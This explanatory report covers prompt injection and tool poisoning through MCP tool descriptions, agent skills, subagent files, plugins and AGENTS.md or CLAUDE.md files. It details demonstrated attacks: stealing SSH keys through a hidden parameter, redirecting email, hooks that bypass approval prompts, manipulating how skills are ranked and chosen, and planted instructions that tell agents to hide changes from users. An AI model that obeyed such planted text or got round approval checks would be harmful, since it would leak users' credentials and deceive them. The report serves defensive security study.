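# Prompt injection in tool descriptions and shared AI agent definitions

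## What does an agent read when it loads a tool or a shared definition?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Much of what it reads comes from people its user has never met. Tool authors write the descriptions that tell the model what their tools do. Other people publish packaged skills, role files for helper agents, and plugins that bundle all of these, often through public marketplaces. Prompt injection in tool descriptions and shared agent definitions means writing instructions into that text so that the agent leaks data, runs commands or misuses tools its user trusts. Whether those instructions can work depends first on which text reaches the model, when it arrives and how the model can interpret it.

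### From the user's sentence to a tool call

A language model without tools can only write text. As Granados (2026) describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, the model lists the steps and the user carries them out, opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email. With tools, the model's output can trigger those steps. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a tool into executable code, which does the work, and a description in ordinary language. The code stays with the application, and the model reads only the description.

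Suppose a user asks whether to take an umbrella in New York. The application (the program around the model, such as a chat app or the coding agent Claude Code) assembles one text from the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, and the conversation so far, in that order, ending with the user's question. The model reads all of it and produces a structured request to call the weather tool with "New York" as the location. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the application parses the request, runs the tool and adds the result, say "72°F, partly cloudy", to the end of the text. The model then reads the updated text and either answers the user or requests another tool. This cycle is called the agent loop, and a coding agent may repeat it dozens of times per job.

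The context window is the amount of text the model can read in one pass, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). The model retains nothing between passes, so each time it has only what the application puts back into the window. As long as the application keeps a tool's description loaded, the model therefore reads every sentence of it at each decision, including decisions that have nothing to do with the tool.

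### The parts of a tool definition

Many third-party tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. A client inside the user's application fetches the list of tools and passes calls to the server. Developers download the protocol's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though this is not the number of people using them.

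The weather tool comes from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the protocol's specification. Its name is `get_weather`, and its description reads "Get current weather information for a location". Its parameter schema, a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts, has one required entry, `location`, with its own description, "City name or zip code". A definition may also include a title and icons to display to the user, a schema for the output, and annotations, which are further claims about how the tool behaves. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. That warning does not mention the description, although the model relies on the description when it picks a tool.

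Descriptions are also meant to influence the model. For a shopping-cart tool, the specification recommends stating in the description that baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity, so that the model can account for this before creating one. Honest descriptions often contain such guidance, so a filter that rejected every description that contains instructions for the model would reject many useful ones.

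The client gets definitions by sending the server a `tools/list` request. Since the July 2026 version, the reply can include an expiry time (five minutes in the specification's example), and the client may reuse its copy until then. A server can also notify clients when the list changes. MCP governs the traffic between client and server, so what the user sees depends on the application. The specification recommends that applications show which tools the model can use and let a person refuse a call, but it does not require a particular interface.

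Applications also differ in when they show definitions to the model. In the simplest arrangement, which Ye and colleagues describe, the application puts all descriptions in the system prompt. Anthropic's developer documentation describes an alternative called tool search. With the feature off, every definition enters the context on every turn. In automatic mode, the application holds definitions back if they would fill more than a set share of the context window, and the model looks up tools as it needs them. GitHub offers a similar setting for its Copilot agents. Holding definitions back is meant to save space, but a planted sentence in a rarely used tool should also reach the model less often.

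Where a tool's code runs matters as much as what its description contains. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP code as running on separately administered servers, which is true of a remote weather service. But a server can also be a program that the application starts on the user's own machine, and GitHub's configuration example launches one with a single command. Such a program normally runs with the user's privileges, so it can open any file the user can open, including saved keys and passwords.

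### Skills, subagents, plugins and project files

Tools are one of five kinds of outside text that an agent commonly loads.

| What the agent loads | Who writes it | When the model reads it | Can it bring code that runs as the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tool definition | The server's author | Every turn, or when a tool search returns it | Yes, if the server runs on the user's machine |
| Agent skill | Anyone who publishes a folder | Name and description from startup; the full text when the task seems to call for it | Yes, as scripts |
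| Subagent definition | The user, a colleague or a plugin author | Name and description from startup; the body when the subagent starts work | Sometimes, through settings in the file |
| Plugin | The plugin's author | As for each part inside it | Yes, including commands that run without the model |
| Project instruction file | The project's maintainers | At the start of a session | No, but it can ask the agent to run commands |

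An agent skill is a folder with an instruction file named SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts. Claude Code introduced the format in October 2025, and OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI now support it. According to Anthropic's engineers, the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill in its system prompt at startup, and the model opens the full SKILL.md only if the skill looks relevant. The skill's author therefore writes both the instructions and the short text the model uses to decide when to read them.

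In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found at least one script in 44.1% of the skills on the marketplace ClawHub, compared with 11.8% to 15.7% in their other three sources. A skill without scripts can still be harmful, because a coding agent usually already has a tool for running shell commands and can run one described in the skill's text if the model follows it. The harm a skill can do also depends on where the user loads it. According to the security firm Pluto Security, the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, on Anthropic's Claude API but has the full privileges of the host machine in Claude Code.

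A subagent is a helper to which the main agent hands part of a job. It works in its own context window and returns only a summary, so most of what it read and did never appears in the main conversation. Its definition is a text file. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* requires two fields at the top, a name and a description of when to delegate. Other fields are optional, such as a list of permitted tools, and a subagent without that list inherits all the tools. The body of the file becomes the subagent's system prompt. The subagent does not receive Claude Code's full system prompt, so when a stranger wrote the file, the stranger's text is used where the developer's instructions would otherwise be.

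Definition files in a user's or project's own folder can also declare MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that the application runs automatically at set moments. For security reasons, Claude Code ignores both fields, and the field that sets the permission mode, in subagents that come from a plugin. All three fields take effect if the user copies the file into the user's or project's folder. Copilot reads similar Markdown files from a project's `.github/agents` folder.

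A plugin is an installable bundle that may hold skills, subagent definitions, hooks and MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Plugins overview*. Anthropic's guide to the folder layout shows that a plugin can also put executable programs on the shell's search path and apply default settings. Anthropic summarizes the permissions as "what the plugin runs, it runs as you". Hooks run without the model having to follow any instruction. Benjamin Kapner, writing for Red Hat in August 2026, notes that a hook tied to the start of a session runs before the user has typed anything. One install command can therefore deliver both ordinary malware in a hook and prompt injection in the text of a skill.

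Project instruction files are stored in a code repository, so anyone who downloads the repository gets them without installing anything. Claude Code reads one named CLAUDE.md, and several other coding agents read AGENTS.md. Maintainers use these files to record how to build the project, which tests to run and what style to follow. In Claude Code, the main agent and most subagents load the file. Soldani (2026) stresses in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that a line in such a file is a preference, whereas the software enforces a permission rule, a distinction that users often miss. If a user writes "never open the credentials folder" in CLAUDE.md, the model treats the line as a request that it may or may not follow, and it may also follow requests in text written by a stranger.

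### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

The form of prompt injection that matters here is indirect prompt injection, in which a model reads text as material for its task, but the text contains instructions that serve someone other than the user. The attacker leaves this text where an agent will find it, such as in a web page, a tool result or a comment on a code change. In the older, direct form, the attacker types something to the model that is meant to override the developer's rules. Liu and colleagues trace the first taxonomies of prompt injection to Perez and Ribeiro, and the demonstration of the indirect form to Greshake and colleagues. Researchers call the attack tool poisoning when the planted text is in a tool's description or other metadata.

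The weakness is that the model receives all its text as a single sequence of tokens, even if the application stores the system prompt, tool definitions, user's message and web pages separately. The markers that show where the user's turn or a tool result begins are also tokens. The model computes its next token from the whole sequence, and nothing in that computation stops it from following instructions in text that was supplied only as information.

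Databases had a similar problem, which engineers largely solved by sending commands and user input through separate channels, so that input could never become a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. Training helps by teaching a model to give the developer and the user more weight than a web page, but this is a learned tendency that unfamiliar wording or an unfamiliar setting can weaken. A sentence can also be both a fact and an instruction, such as "The office closes at five, so send the form before four."

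Shared definitions make the problem harder than web pages do. An agent summarising a web page could in principle treat everything on it as data and lose little, but a skill is useful only if the model follows it. Kapner points out that whoever approves a change to a SKILL.md file approves an addition to the model's instructions. The model therefore cannot simply ignore commands from outside. It would have to work out whether each instruction serves the user, which it cannot tell from the form of the sentence. In Kapner's example, a thorough 200-line skill with three lines that send data elsewhere still reads as a good skill file.

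### Where shared definitions come from

A marketplace here means a public site or index from which people or agents install shared definitions. Some are just lists. Claude Code's plugin marketplaces, for example, are repositories or folders with a catalogue file that lists the plugins and where to fetch them. Claude Code normally adds Anthropic's official catalogue the first time a user starts an interactive session, and users add any others themselves.

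The skill marketplaces are too large for a person to read through. Holzbauer and colleagues report that on 9 March 2026 there were 18,412 skills on ClawHub (which mainly serves users of the agent OpenClaw), 86,800 on skills.sh, and 36,109 on SkillsDirectory. ClawHub hosts the files itself, while the other two point to repositories elsewhere. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 73,193 skills from skillsmp.com and 25,187 from skills.rest. Both registries gather skills by crawling public repositories, and neither enforces central vetting.

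Adding these numbers together would overstate the total, because many skills appear on several sites. Holzbauer and colleagues combined the skills they could download from their three marketplaces with those from a separate search of GitHub, the code-hosting site where most of the files are stored. After removing identical copies, they had 238,180 distinct skills. The marketplaces also listed 21,800 skills that were no longer in the repositories they linked to.

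## How can a tool's description hijack an agent?

In April 2025, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer got a coding agent to hand over a user's login keys by giving it a tool that adds two numbers. Their report, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), introduced the term "tool poisoning" for this attack. Invariant Labs develops security software for agents, so it stood to gain from the finding, but it published the tool's full definition so others could repeat the test.

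### The adding tool

The agent was built into Cursor, a code editor and popular MCP client. The tool's code only added two numbers. Its definition listed those numbers as parameters, along with a text parameter called `sidenote` that addition doesn't need. The researchers began the description with a plain statement that the tool adds two numbers, then wrote instructions for the model in a passage marked as important. The model was to read two private files and pass their contents in `sidenote`, because the tool would supposedly not work otherwise. It was also to talk about the mathematics of addition without mentioning the files. One file held Cursor's MCP settings, which typically include access keys for other services. The other held the user's private SSH key, which lets its holder log in to other computers.

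The attack then followed the ordinary agent loop. The user asked for a sum. The model read the request together with the description and, since a coding agent can open files, opened both files, which put their contents in its context. It then generated a call to the adding tool, with the two numbers as arguments and the stolen text in `sidenote`. Cursor prompted the user to approve the call, and once the user did, it sent everything, including the keys, to the attacker's server. The server returned the correct sum, which the model gave to the user with some remarks on arithmetic.

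| Moment | What the user saw | What the model had in its context |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | A simple tool for adding numbers | The full description, including the planted instructions |
| Approval | The tool's name and a shortened view of its input | A call containing the text of both files |
| After the call | The sum and an explanation of addition | The result and everything the agent had read |

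The planted text matters most when the malicious server runs elsewhere or in a sandbox, because the agent can then fetch files that the server can't reach. A server on the user's own machine could usually open the same files itself. Security engineers call this a confused deputy attack: someone who lacks authority gets a program that has it to act for them. In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, the programmer Willison (2025) considers language models extremely vulnerable to such attacks because they act on any text that sounds convincing.

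The approval step failed because Cursor's dialog did not show what the user was approving. It displayed a short summary of the tool's name, and even the expanded view left out part of the input, including the whole SSH key. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, compared seven MCP clients and found that Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, and the coding agent Cline list every parameter. Users still have to scroll sideways to read a long value, and they often get into the habit of approving calls without reading them. Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions before passing them to the model.

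Invariant Labs showed that the attack could work on one agent in the spring of 2025. It did not measure how often.

### A description that changes another tool

In the second experiment, nobody used the adding tool. The researchers connected Cursor to both a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a malicious server with the adding tool. They filled the adding tool's description with false information about email. They wrote that while the adding tool was available, every message had to go to one particular address (the attacker's) to avoid technical problems, and that the real recipient belonged in the body of the message. They also warned that doing otherwise would crash the application and lose data, and asked the model not to bother the user with this detail.

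The user then asked the agent to email a named person. The agent called the trusted email tool but entered the attacker's address as the recipient. It did not tell the user, who could have found the change only in the call's arguments.

In tool shadowing, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another, trusted tool. This works because the model reads all the loaded descriptions as one text, and nothing prevents one server's descriptions from including statements about an email tool that another server provides.

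Shadowing leaves fewer traces than the first attack. The email tool's code is sound, the log shows the tool the user expected, and the malicious server receives no call. If the server's owner adds the text only after the user has approved the tool, which is known as a rug pull, even a careful reading at installation would not reveal it.

Willison describes how Invariant Labs soon combined these elements in an attack on WhatsApp. The agent had a trusted server for the user's WhatsApp account and a malicious server whose only tool was described as providing a fact of the day. The planted text instructed the agent to send the user's next message to the attacker's number, along with earlier conversations. Cursor asked for approval, but its dialog showed the attacker's number and a short greeting, with the stolen conversations hidden past the edge of the window.

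### Attacks that act before any tool runs

The MCP specification recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls, but this protects the user fully only if a tool can do no harm until the agent calls it. *Jumping the line*, a report by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains how a tool can do harm earlier, which the firm calls line jumping. Unless the application uses tool search, a server's tool descriptions enter the model's context as soon as the client connects. Text planted in them can then influence the model before the user has any call to approve.

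Trail of Bits gives the example of a tool that supposedly describes the user's workstation. Its description contains the false statement that the computer runs an unusual operating system on which every shell command needs a certain prefix. The prefix is itself a command that lets every account on the machine read and change the files in the user's home directory. When the user asks an ordinary question, such as how much disk space is left, the agent uses a different tool to run the prefix together with the legitimate command. Trail of Bits reports that the applications and models it tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the false statement.

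The attacker in this example relies mostly on misinformation. A model trained to distrust strange orders may still act on a false claim about the computer it is working on, because honest tool descriptions are full of similar technical details.

According to Trail of Bits, line jumping defeats two of MCP's protections. The first is user consent, which covers tool calls, but the attack starts before any call, when the model reads the list of tools. The second is the use of a separate connection for each server to prevent servers from interfering with one another. The model reads text from all of them and can follow one server's instructions when using another's tools. The firm also lists other uses of the attack but reports no tests of them, such as making the agent copy any code it sees, write subtle weaknesses into new code or suppress security alerts.

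A user who inspected every shell command could still notice the prefix, but Trail of Bits doubts that many would. Several code editors let users turn off command approval, and people tend to ask an assistant about things they do not know well, where they are least able to spot a wrong addition.

### Explicit and implicit poisoning

In explicit poisoning, the agent calls the poisoned tool, as in the first Cursor experiment, where the call delivered the keys. In implicit poisoning, the agent never calls the poisoned tool, but the tool's description steers it to a legitimate tool with more power than the task requires. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes implicit poisoning in a threat model with three tools.

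Suppose a trusted server offers one tool for reading files and another for writing them. The user asks the agent to read a file, so the agent should use the reading tool. The attacker wants it to use the writing tool instead and alter something sensitive, such as an SSH key, so they publish a third tool on a separate server, with a description that makes the writing tool seem necessary. Li and colleagues assume that the user is honest and the application trustworthy. The attacker cannot see the user's requests or the inside of the model, but can read the trusted server's list of tools to find a powerful one to target.

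The attack succeeds if the agent makes the harmful call with the writing tool and never runs the attacker's tool. Software that watches for calls to suspicious tools therefore doesn't detect it. However, the attacker must write the planted text to fit the other tools the user has installed, which an explicit attack does not require.

The email experiment does not quite fit this definition, because Li and colleagues require the harmful call to go to a different tool from the one the request needed. The agent never called the adding tool, but it used the tool the user had asked for, and the planted text changed only the recipient.

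They count an attack as successful only if the agent makes the intended harmful call. In the other runs, the agent ignored the planted text and used the right tool, called the poisoned tool directly, or did something else, such as using another tool or refusing. With hand-written descriptions from an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, the model GPT-4o-mini made the harmful call in 54.0% of runs, ignored the planted text in 26.1% and called the poisoned tool in 18.7%. The 18.7% count as failed attacks, even though the agent used a stranger's tool because of its poisoned description. The 26.1% is therefore a better measure of how often the agent behaved properly, and it is well below the 46% that a success rate of 54.0% might suggest.

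### Winning the choice against honest tools

An attacker can also put the harmful behavior in the tool's code and write the description only to get the agent to pick the tool. The agent sees only what the tool returns, so a malicious database tool can answer a query correctly while copying the data elsewhere. Its description may contain only promotional language, which honest developers also use.

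In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways to get an agent to choose an attacker's tool over a trusted one. In name collision, the attacker gives the tool almost the same name as the trusted one, such as by adding a version number. In preference manipulation, the attacker copies the trusted tool's description and adds a sentence of praise. The benchmark's two other categories for tool definitions are prompt injection, meaning planted instructions like those in the Cursor experiments, and out-of-scope parameters, such as `sidenote`, which collect information the tool does not need. On average, agents filled in out-of-scope parameters in 76.5% of the benchmark's runs, though its example collects only the name of the language model, which is far less sensitive than a key.

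Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks with working tools on ten models. They counted an imitation as successful only if the agent chose it and then took a harmful step, such as obeying a fake error message. Copied names followed by fake errors succeeded in 14.62% of runs on average. Added praise succeeded in 30.38% to 42.50%, depending on the harmful step. The study did not measure selection separately, but agents must have chosen the imitations at least this often, and probably more, since an agent can choose a tool without taking the harmful step. For GPT-4o-mini, added praise succeeded in 5.00% of runs when the harmful step was filling in an unnecessary parameter, and in 53.75% when the tool's reply was disguised as a message from the user.

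*Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, October 2026) measured how a tool's description affects whether an agent selects it. The attacker cannot see the target agent, its users' requests or its exact set of tools, but can collect public tools, have a language model rewrite a description repeatedly, test the versions on a substitute agent and publish the most successful one. In the main experiments, the agent had 10 to 20 tools, including an honest tool for the task and a malicious imitation. An agent with no preference between those two would choose the imitation about half the time.

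Llama-3.3-70B chose the imitation tool in about 88% of cases in both sets of single-tool tasks when ten tools were available, and in about 80% when twenty were. The researchers had used the same model to refine the descriptions, which might have made it especially susceptible, but the descriptions also worked on models they had not used for this, at rates from 74.46% to 92.13%, with the highest on GPT-5. When three legitimate tools could also do the job, the imitation was still chosen 75.88% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

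Blunt wording had mixed results on Llama-3.3-70B. Descriptions with a demand for attention marked as important won 48.22% and 44.60% of choices in the two ten-tool tests, no better than chance. Descriptions from ToolHijacker, an earlier attack method, openly order the agent to choose the tool. They won 75.17% and 82.97%, not far behind the refined descriptions. Both blunt kinds were easier to spot than the refined ones, and human participants ranked them as the most suspicious. Participants found the refined descriptions hardly more suspicious than honest ones, and automated detectors flagged few of them. Dai and colleagues built no harmful tools, so their study measures how often agents choose an imitation but not the damage that would follow.

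An agent can choose only among the tools it finds, and in a marketplace with tens of thousands of skills, the search ranking largely determines what it finds. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) tested both search and selection with 100 skills from ClawHub, the 20 top-listed in each of five categories, including email, travel and tax. They changed only the text of SKILL.md.

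Skill registries commonly convert the search query and each skill's text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and rank skills by how close their embeddings are to the query's. The researchers used a program to choose about 20 tokens that would bring a skill closer to a query, then added them to each file, roughly 1% of its length. With an embedding model from OpenAI, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86.14% of cases. Ranked against the 20 skills in its category, it reached the top ten 80% of the time and the top three 56% of the time. An unaltered skill from the same group would average about 50% and 15%. Text tuned on other embedding models helped less.

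ClawHub also takes popularity into account, so Saha and colleagues built a scoring formula modelled on its ranking:

score = word match + embedding similarity + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

They gave the altered skills 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills, and the altered skills beat the baseline in 74.14% of cases. They also tested an attacker who starts with no downloads, using the 50 newest skills on the site. The altered versions won 94.00% of comparisons at launch but only 40.00% an hour later. The logarithm gives the first few downloads the most weight, so the win rate probably fell because the real skills had gathered downloads by then. Counting downloads therefore gives some protection against a new attacker, at least until the attacker's skills gather downloads too.

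To test selection, the researchers added one sentence to a skill's description, which the agent reads before it opens the skill. The sentence exaggerated the skill's abilities, urged the agent to use it, or claimed that it was well maintained or trustworthy. The agent then chose between the original and the altered copy for a task that suited both. In 2,000 trials for each of four models, the agents chose the altered copy 77.6% of the time on average. Exaggeration and urging worked best. The added sentence would probably matter less if the skills differed in substance, because here it was the only difference between the two copies.

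The search and selection results cannot simply be multiplied to give the chance that an altered skill reaches the agent, because Saha and colleagues tested the two stages separately. *MetaCascade* (2026) notes this in its review of earlier attacks on skills. In practice, an altered skill would have to appear in the search results and then compete with whatever else the search returned.

### What an attack needs

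Willison says the danger comes from combining private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. In the first Cursor experiment, the private data was in files the agent could open, the untrusted instructions were in the adding tool's description, and the `sidenote` parameter was the way to send data out. If any of these had been missing, the agent could not have leaked the keys. For example, an agent without access to the user's files would have had no keys to put in `sidenote`.

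The malicious text, the private data and the means of sending that data out can come from different sources. In the WhatsApp attack, the trusted server supplied both the private conversations and the means of sending them, so the malicious server only had to supply text. A user who grants a new tool no permissions may therefore still be exposed, because the agent already has permissions through other tools. In a selection attack, the malicious tool is itself the means of sending data out, since the agent passes it data as part of the job.

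An attacker can do damage without sending any data out. The prefix in the Trail of Bits example would open up the user's home directory, and an agent instructed to delete or alter files needs only a tool that can do it. Untrusted text can also come from sources other than a tool's description. Willison points out that the WhatsApp server could be vulnerable even with no malicious server installed, because anyone who can message the user can put instructions in front of the model.

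## How can a shared skill, agent definition or plugin run commands and steal data?

A tool's description can only influence the model, but a skill can also include programs, so its author can put malicious instructions in SKILL.md or malicious code in a bundled script. The instructions work only if the model follows them, and the agent then carries them out with whatever permissions it has. A script runs with the user's permissions, and the model can't control what it does once the agent has started it. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills in the two registries they crawled, and attackers have run campaigns on ClawHub.

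### Instructions and scripts in a skill

Clawsights is a website that offers to rank people by how much they use Claude Code. To take part, a user installs a skill from the site's public GitHub repository. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) describes what happens when the user runs the skill. In the first step, the agent gets the user's GitHub login token from GitHub's command-line program. In the fifth, it sends the token to the Clawsights site along with a report on the user's activity. The skill needs no script for this. Depending on the token's scope and the employer's policies, whoever holds the token may be able to reach private code and package registries.

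Datadog, which sells security software for coding agents, calls the skill a clear attempt to steal credentials. The site's owners might have wanted the token only to check who was uploading, since the instructions don't show what happens to it afterwards, but the user loses control of it either way.

Datadog then ran the skill in Claude Code, changing only the upload address so that the token would go to Datadog's own server. Claude Opus 4.6, set to maximum reasoning, described the theft and refused to continue. In later tests, the newer Opus 4.7 ran the same skill without identifying the theft. Datadog saw this consistently but doesn't report how many runs it did, and it warns against treating the result as a guarantee about any model version. Even so, users evidently can't assume that a newer model will catch an attack that an older one caught.

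A harmful script needs less cooperation from the model. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called pptx_skill for making and editing PowerPoint presentations. Its editing instructions require the agent to finish by running a bundled backup script on the edited file. When a user asks for a change to some slides, the agent makes the change and runs the script, which uploads the whole presentation to an outside server.

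This skill takes a document rather than credentials, and the server's name includes the word "skillject", so researchers may have built it as a test sample. But unless the script runs in a sandbox, an attacker could steal credentials in almost the same way, by making it open a saved login key instead of the presentation.

Neither the instruction nor the script in pptx_skill is strong evidence of malice by itself. A backup step is routine, and Zhao and colleagues point out that many legitimate skills send data over the network. A reviewer has to trace the file from the instruction into the script to see that private material leaves the machine.

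In both skills, the model had a chance to refuse. Claude Code's dynamic context feature can remove that chance. A skill's author can mark shell commands in SKILL.md, and Claude Code runs them while preparing the text for the model, replacing each command with its output. An honest skill might use this to insert the latest code changes before asking the model to summarize them.

Datadog added such commands to its copy of Clawsights so that the application itself fetched and uploaded the token. It also had the skill pre-approve shell commands, which a skill may do for the turn in which it runs. The model read the resulting text and said it would not execute the skill, but the token had already been sent. Training a model to resist prompt injection does not stop this attack, because the commands run before the model receives the text. Administrators can turn the feature off for skills from users,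 projects and plugins. According to Soldani, Claude Code also does not run these commands in skills that it syncs from a user's claude.ai account to the user's machine.

### Hostile subagent definitions

A skill adds instructions to the user's existing agent, while a subagent definition sets up another agent and uses the body of the file as its system prompt. A hostile author could write a description that gets the main agent to delegate sensitive work to the subagent, such as checking configuration files that contain keys, and a body that contains instructions to send the keys elsewhere. The main conversation would receive only the subagent's summary.

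The other fields matter too. The table combines Anthropic's documentation with Soldani's account of the limits. It describes what the rules would allow an attacker to do rather than attacks that someone has carried out.

| Part of the file | What a hostile author could do with it | What limits this in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Attract jobs that the user meant for another subagent | The user can name the subagent that should do the job |
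| Body | Supply planted instructions as the system prompt | The model may refuse to follow them |
| Tool list | Leave it out, so that the subagent inherits every tool | The user can add a list before using the file |
| Permission mode | Ask for fewer approval prompts | Several modes of the main session override it, and Claude Code ignores it in plugins |
| Hooks and MCP servers | Have the application start programs on the user's machine | Claude Code ignores both fields in plugins |

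The permission mode set in an agent definition often has no effect. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions normally start in auto mode, where a classifier, rather than the user, decides on many of the agent's actions. A subagent started from such a session also runs in auto mode, whatever its file requests. This also cancels any stricter mode that careful users may have written into their own definitions. Soldani therefore advises making a reviewing subagent read-only through its tool list, since a subagent without a writing tool can't write in any mode.

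A hostile file can also replace a trusted one with the same name. Claude Code identifies a subagent by the name written inside its file. When two definitions share a name, it gives priority to definitions set by an organization's administrators, then to those passed on the command line, those in the project's folder, those in the user's own folder, and finally those in plugins.

A project's subagents therefore take priority over the user's own. If a developer has written a subagent called `code-reviewer` and opens a downloaded repository that contains another with that name, Claude Code will use the repository's version. A project file can also replace a built-in subagent. The built-in Explore can search a codebase but not write or edit files, whereas a project file named Explore, with no tool list, would inherit every tool. Plugins are less able to replace other subagents this way, because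 they have the lowest priority and Claude Code adds the plugin's name to the names of its subagents.

Delegating a job to a subagent doesn't reduce the damage a hijacked agent can do. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in nine combinations of agent and permission mode. In all 45 runs, a subagent could write outside the project's folder if its parent agent could, and not otherwise. The study also had a subagent forge the sender's name in the report it returned, but did not test whether the forgery changed what the parent agent did.

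Other coding agents use similar files with different rules. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, finds that OpenCode also loads custom agents from Markdown files. An OpenCode subagent inherits only its parent's prohibitions, so its own settings and the program's defaults determine whether it can do anything the user has not forbidden.

Several research groups have scanned skills, but no one appears to have published a large scan of subagent definitions. The proportion of shared definitions that are hostile is therefore unknown.

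### What plugins add

Installing a plugin normally also enables it. Soldani explains that permission rules and the sandbox apply to the model's tool calls but don't cover the hooks, background programs or MCP servers that a plugin starts itself. A plugin's default settings can also make one of its agents the main agent, unless the user has already chosen one. The plugin author's text then becomes the system prompt of the user's main session.

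*Hijacking Claude Code via Injected Marketplace Plugins*, by the security firm PromptArmor, demonstrates an attack in which a hook removes an approval prompt and planted text makes the agent do something that would normally need approval. The user first adds a marketplace from GitHub and installs a plugin advertised as a debugging aid. The plugin contains a hook and a command (here, a shortcut to a stored prompt).

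The firm tried two versions of the hook. One ran each time the user submitted a prompt and rewrote Claude Code's permission file so that curl, a standard program for sending data over the internet, no longer needed approval. The other ran before each tool call and automatically approved any use of curl. When the user invoked the debugging command, the model received instructions to gather relevant material from the codebase and send it to an outside service, described as helping with the answer. The agent searched the user's code and sent what it found to the service, which was the attacker's server. Claude Code showed no approval prompt.

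This attack worked only if the user installed the plugin and used its command, and the model accepted the story about the debugging service. In some tests, the new permissions set by the first hook took effect only after the user started another session. PromptArmor gives no success rate. It also tested whether people would trust the source, using a GitHub account that imitated Anthropic's. Several strangers invited that account to work on their projects, one of which was private.

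The hook ran as the user, so it could have read and sent the files without the model, and the planted text gave the attacker no additional access. PromptArmor used the model because it expected conventional security tools to be less likely to notice.

Claude Code's permission rules now stop part of this. By November 2026, according to Soldani, a rule that forbids a tool call or requires asking the user first applied even if a hook had approved the call. But plugins can now also include mods, which are code that runs inside Claude Code. A mod can approve a call that such a rule forbids, unless a built-in guard is active. The guard loads on machines with settings managed by an organization and in sessions that use a Team or Enterprise login, so many people who work on their own computers don't have it.

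In the second demonstration, described in *When Your Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* (Abutbul, 2026), an ordinary request led to malicious code being installed. Abutbul built a plugin for Prompt Security, a company owned by the security firm SentinelOne. The plugin's skill claimed to keep a project's dependencies (the outside libraries the project uses) up to date and secure. A developer added an unofficial marketplace, installed the plugin and asked Claude Code to add httpx, a Python library for making web requests.

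Claude Code used the skill for the job. The skill fetched httpx from a source the attacker controlled instead of the official index, and it changed the project's dependency list so that later installations would get the altered version too. The library loaded normally and the example code worked. The developer saw routine package installation messages.

Abutbul says the altered library could copy secret settings or open a back door, but he describes only the redirected installation, not a theft. He gives no success rate and does not explain how much of the redirection was in the skill's text and how much in its code. The changed dependency list may be the most lasting part of the attack. Removing the plugin would not restore the list, and a colleague who installed the project from it could get the altered library without using the plugin.

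### Instruction and settings files that arrive with code

Downloaded code can affect an agent even if the user has never installed a skill or plugin. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows this with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A developer asked Codex to change the greeting printed by a small program, which used a malicious library written by NVIDIA's security testers. When Codex prepared the project in a fresh, isolated environment, the library's code ran there and wrote a project instruction file, AGENTS.md.

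Codex followed the planted file's instructions. It added a five-minute pause to the start of the program and opened a pull request (a proposal to merge a change into the shared code) with a summary that did not mention the pause. The file also told the agent to ignore the user's request, and the greeting is unchanged in the code that NVIDIA published. A developer who checked the result would at least have noticed that the job had not been done.

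NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly increase the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because the attacker must already be able to run code.

OpenAI is right about the damage in this test, because the library was part of the program and could have paused it without an agent's help. The agent may add more risk in an isolated environment like this one, where internet access was turned off. Malicious code there has few ways to affect anything outside the environment, and the agent's pull request gives it one. If someone merges the change, it stays in the project even after the developers remove the library.

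An attacker can also plant the file without a compromised dependency, which the reply assumes is needed. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a case from October 2026, an AGENTS.md file that the security firm Forever Security found on a customer's computer. Websites can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval, and Codex follows an AGENTS.md there once the user has worked in that folder. In more than 90% of attempts in the firm's tests, Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package named in the file. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, ran the attacker's command again.

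OpenAI's argument doesn't cover this case, because here the instructions led to the code running. In NVIDIA's test, the attacker ran code first and planted instructions afterwards. This case is still limited evidence, because nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer, and the attack works only if the user opens Codex in the Downloads folder.

Forever Security also wrote a CLAUDE.md file to test Claude Code, which it found much harder to fool. The file contained instructions to save a setting that would send the agent's requests through the attacker's server, disguised as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code saved the setting in about half the tests. The requests carried the user's login token, which the researchers used to take over the account.

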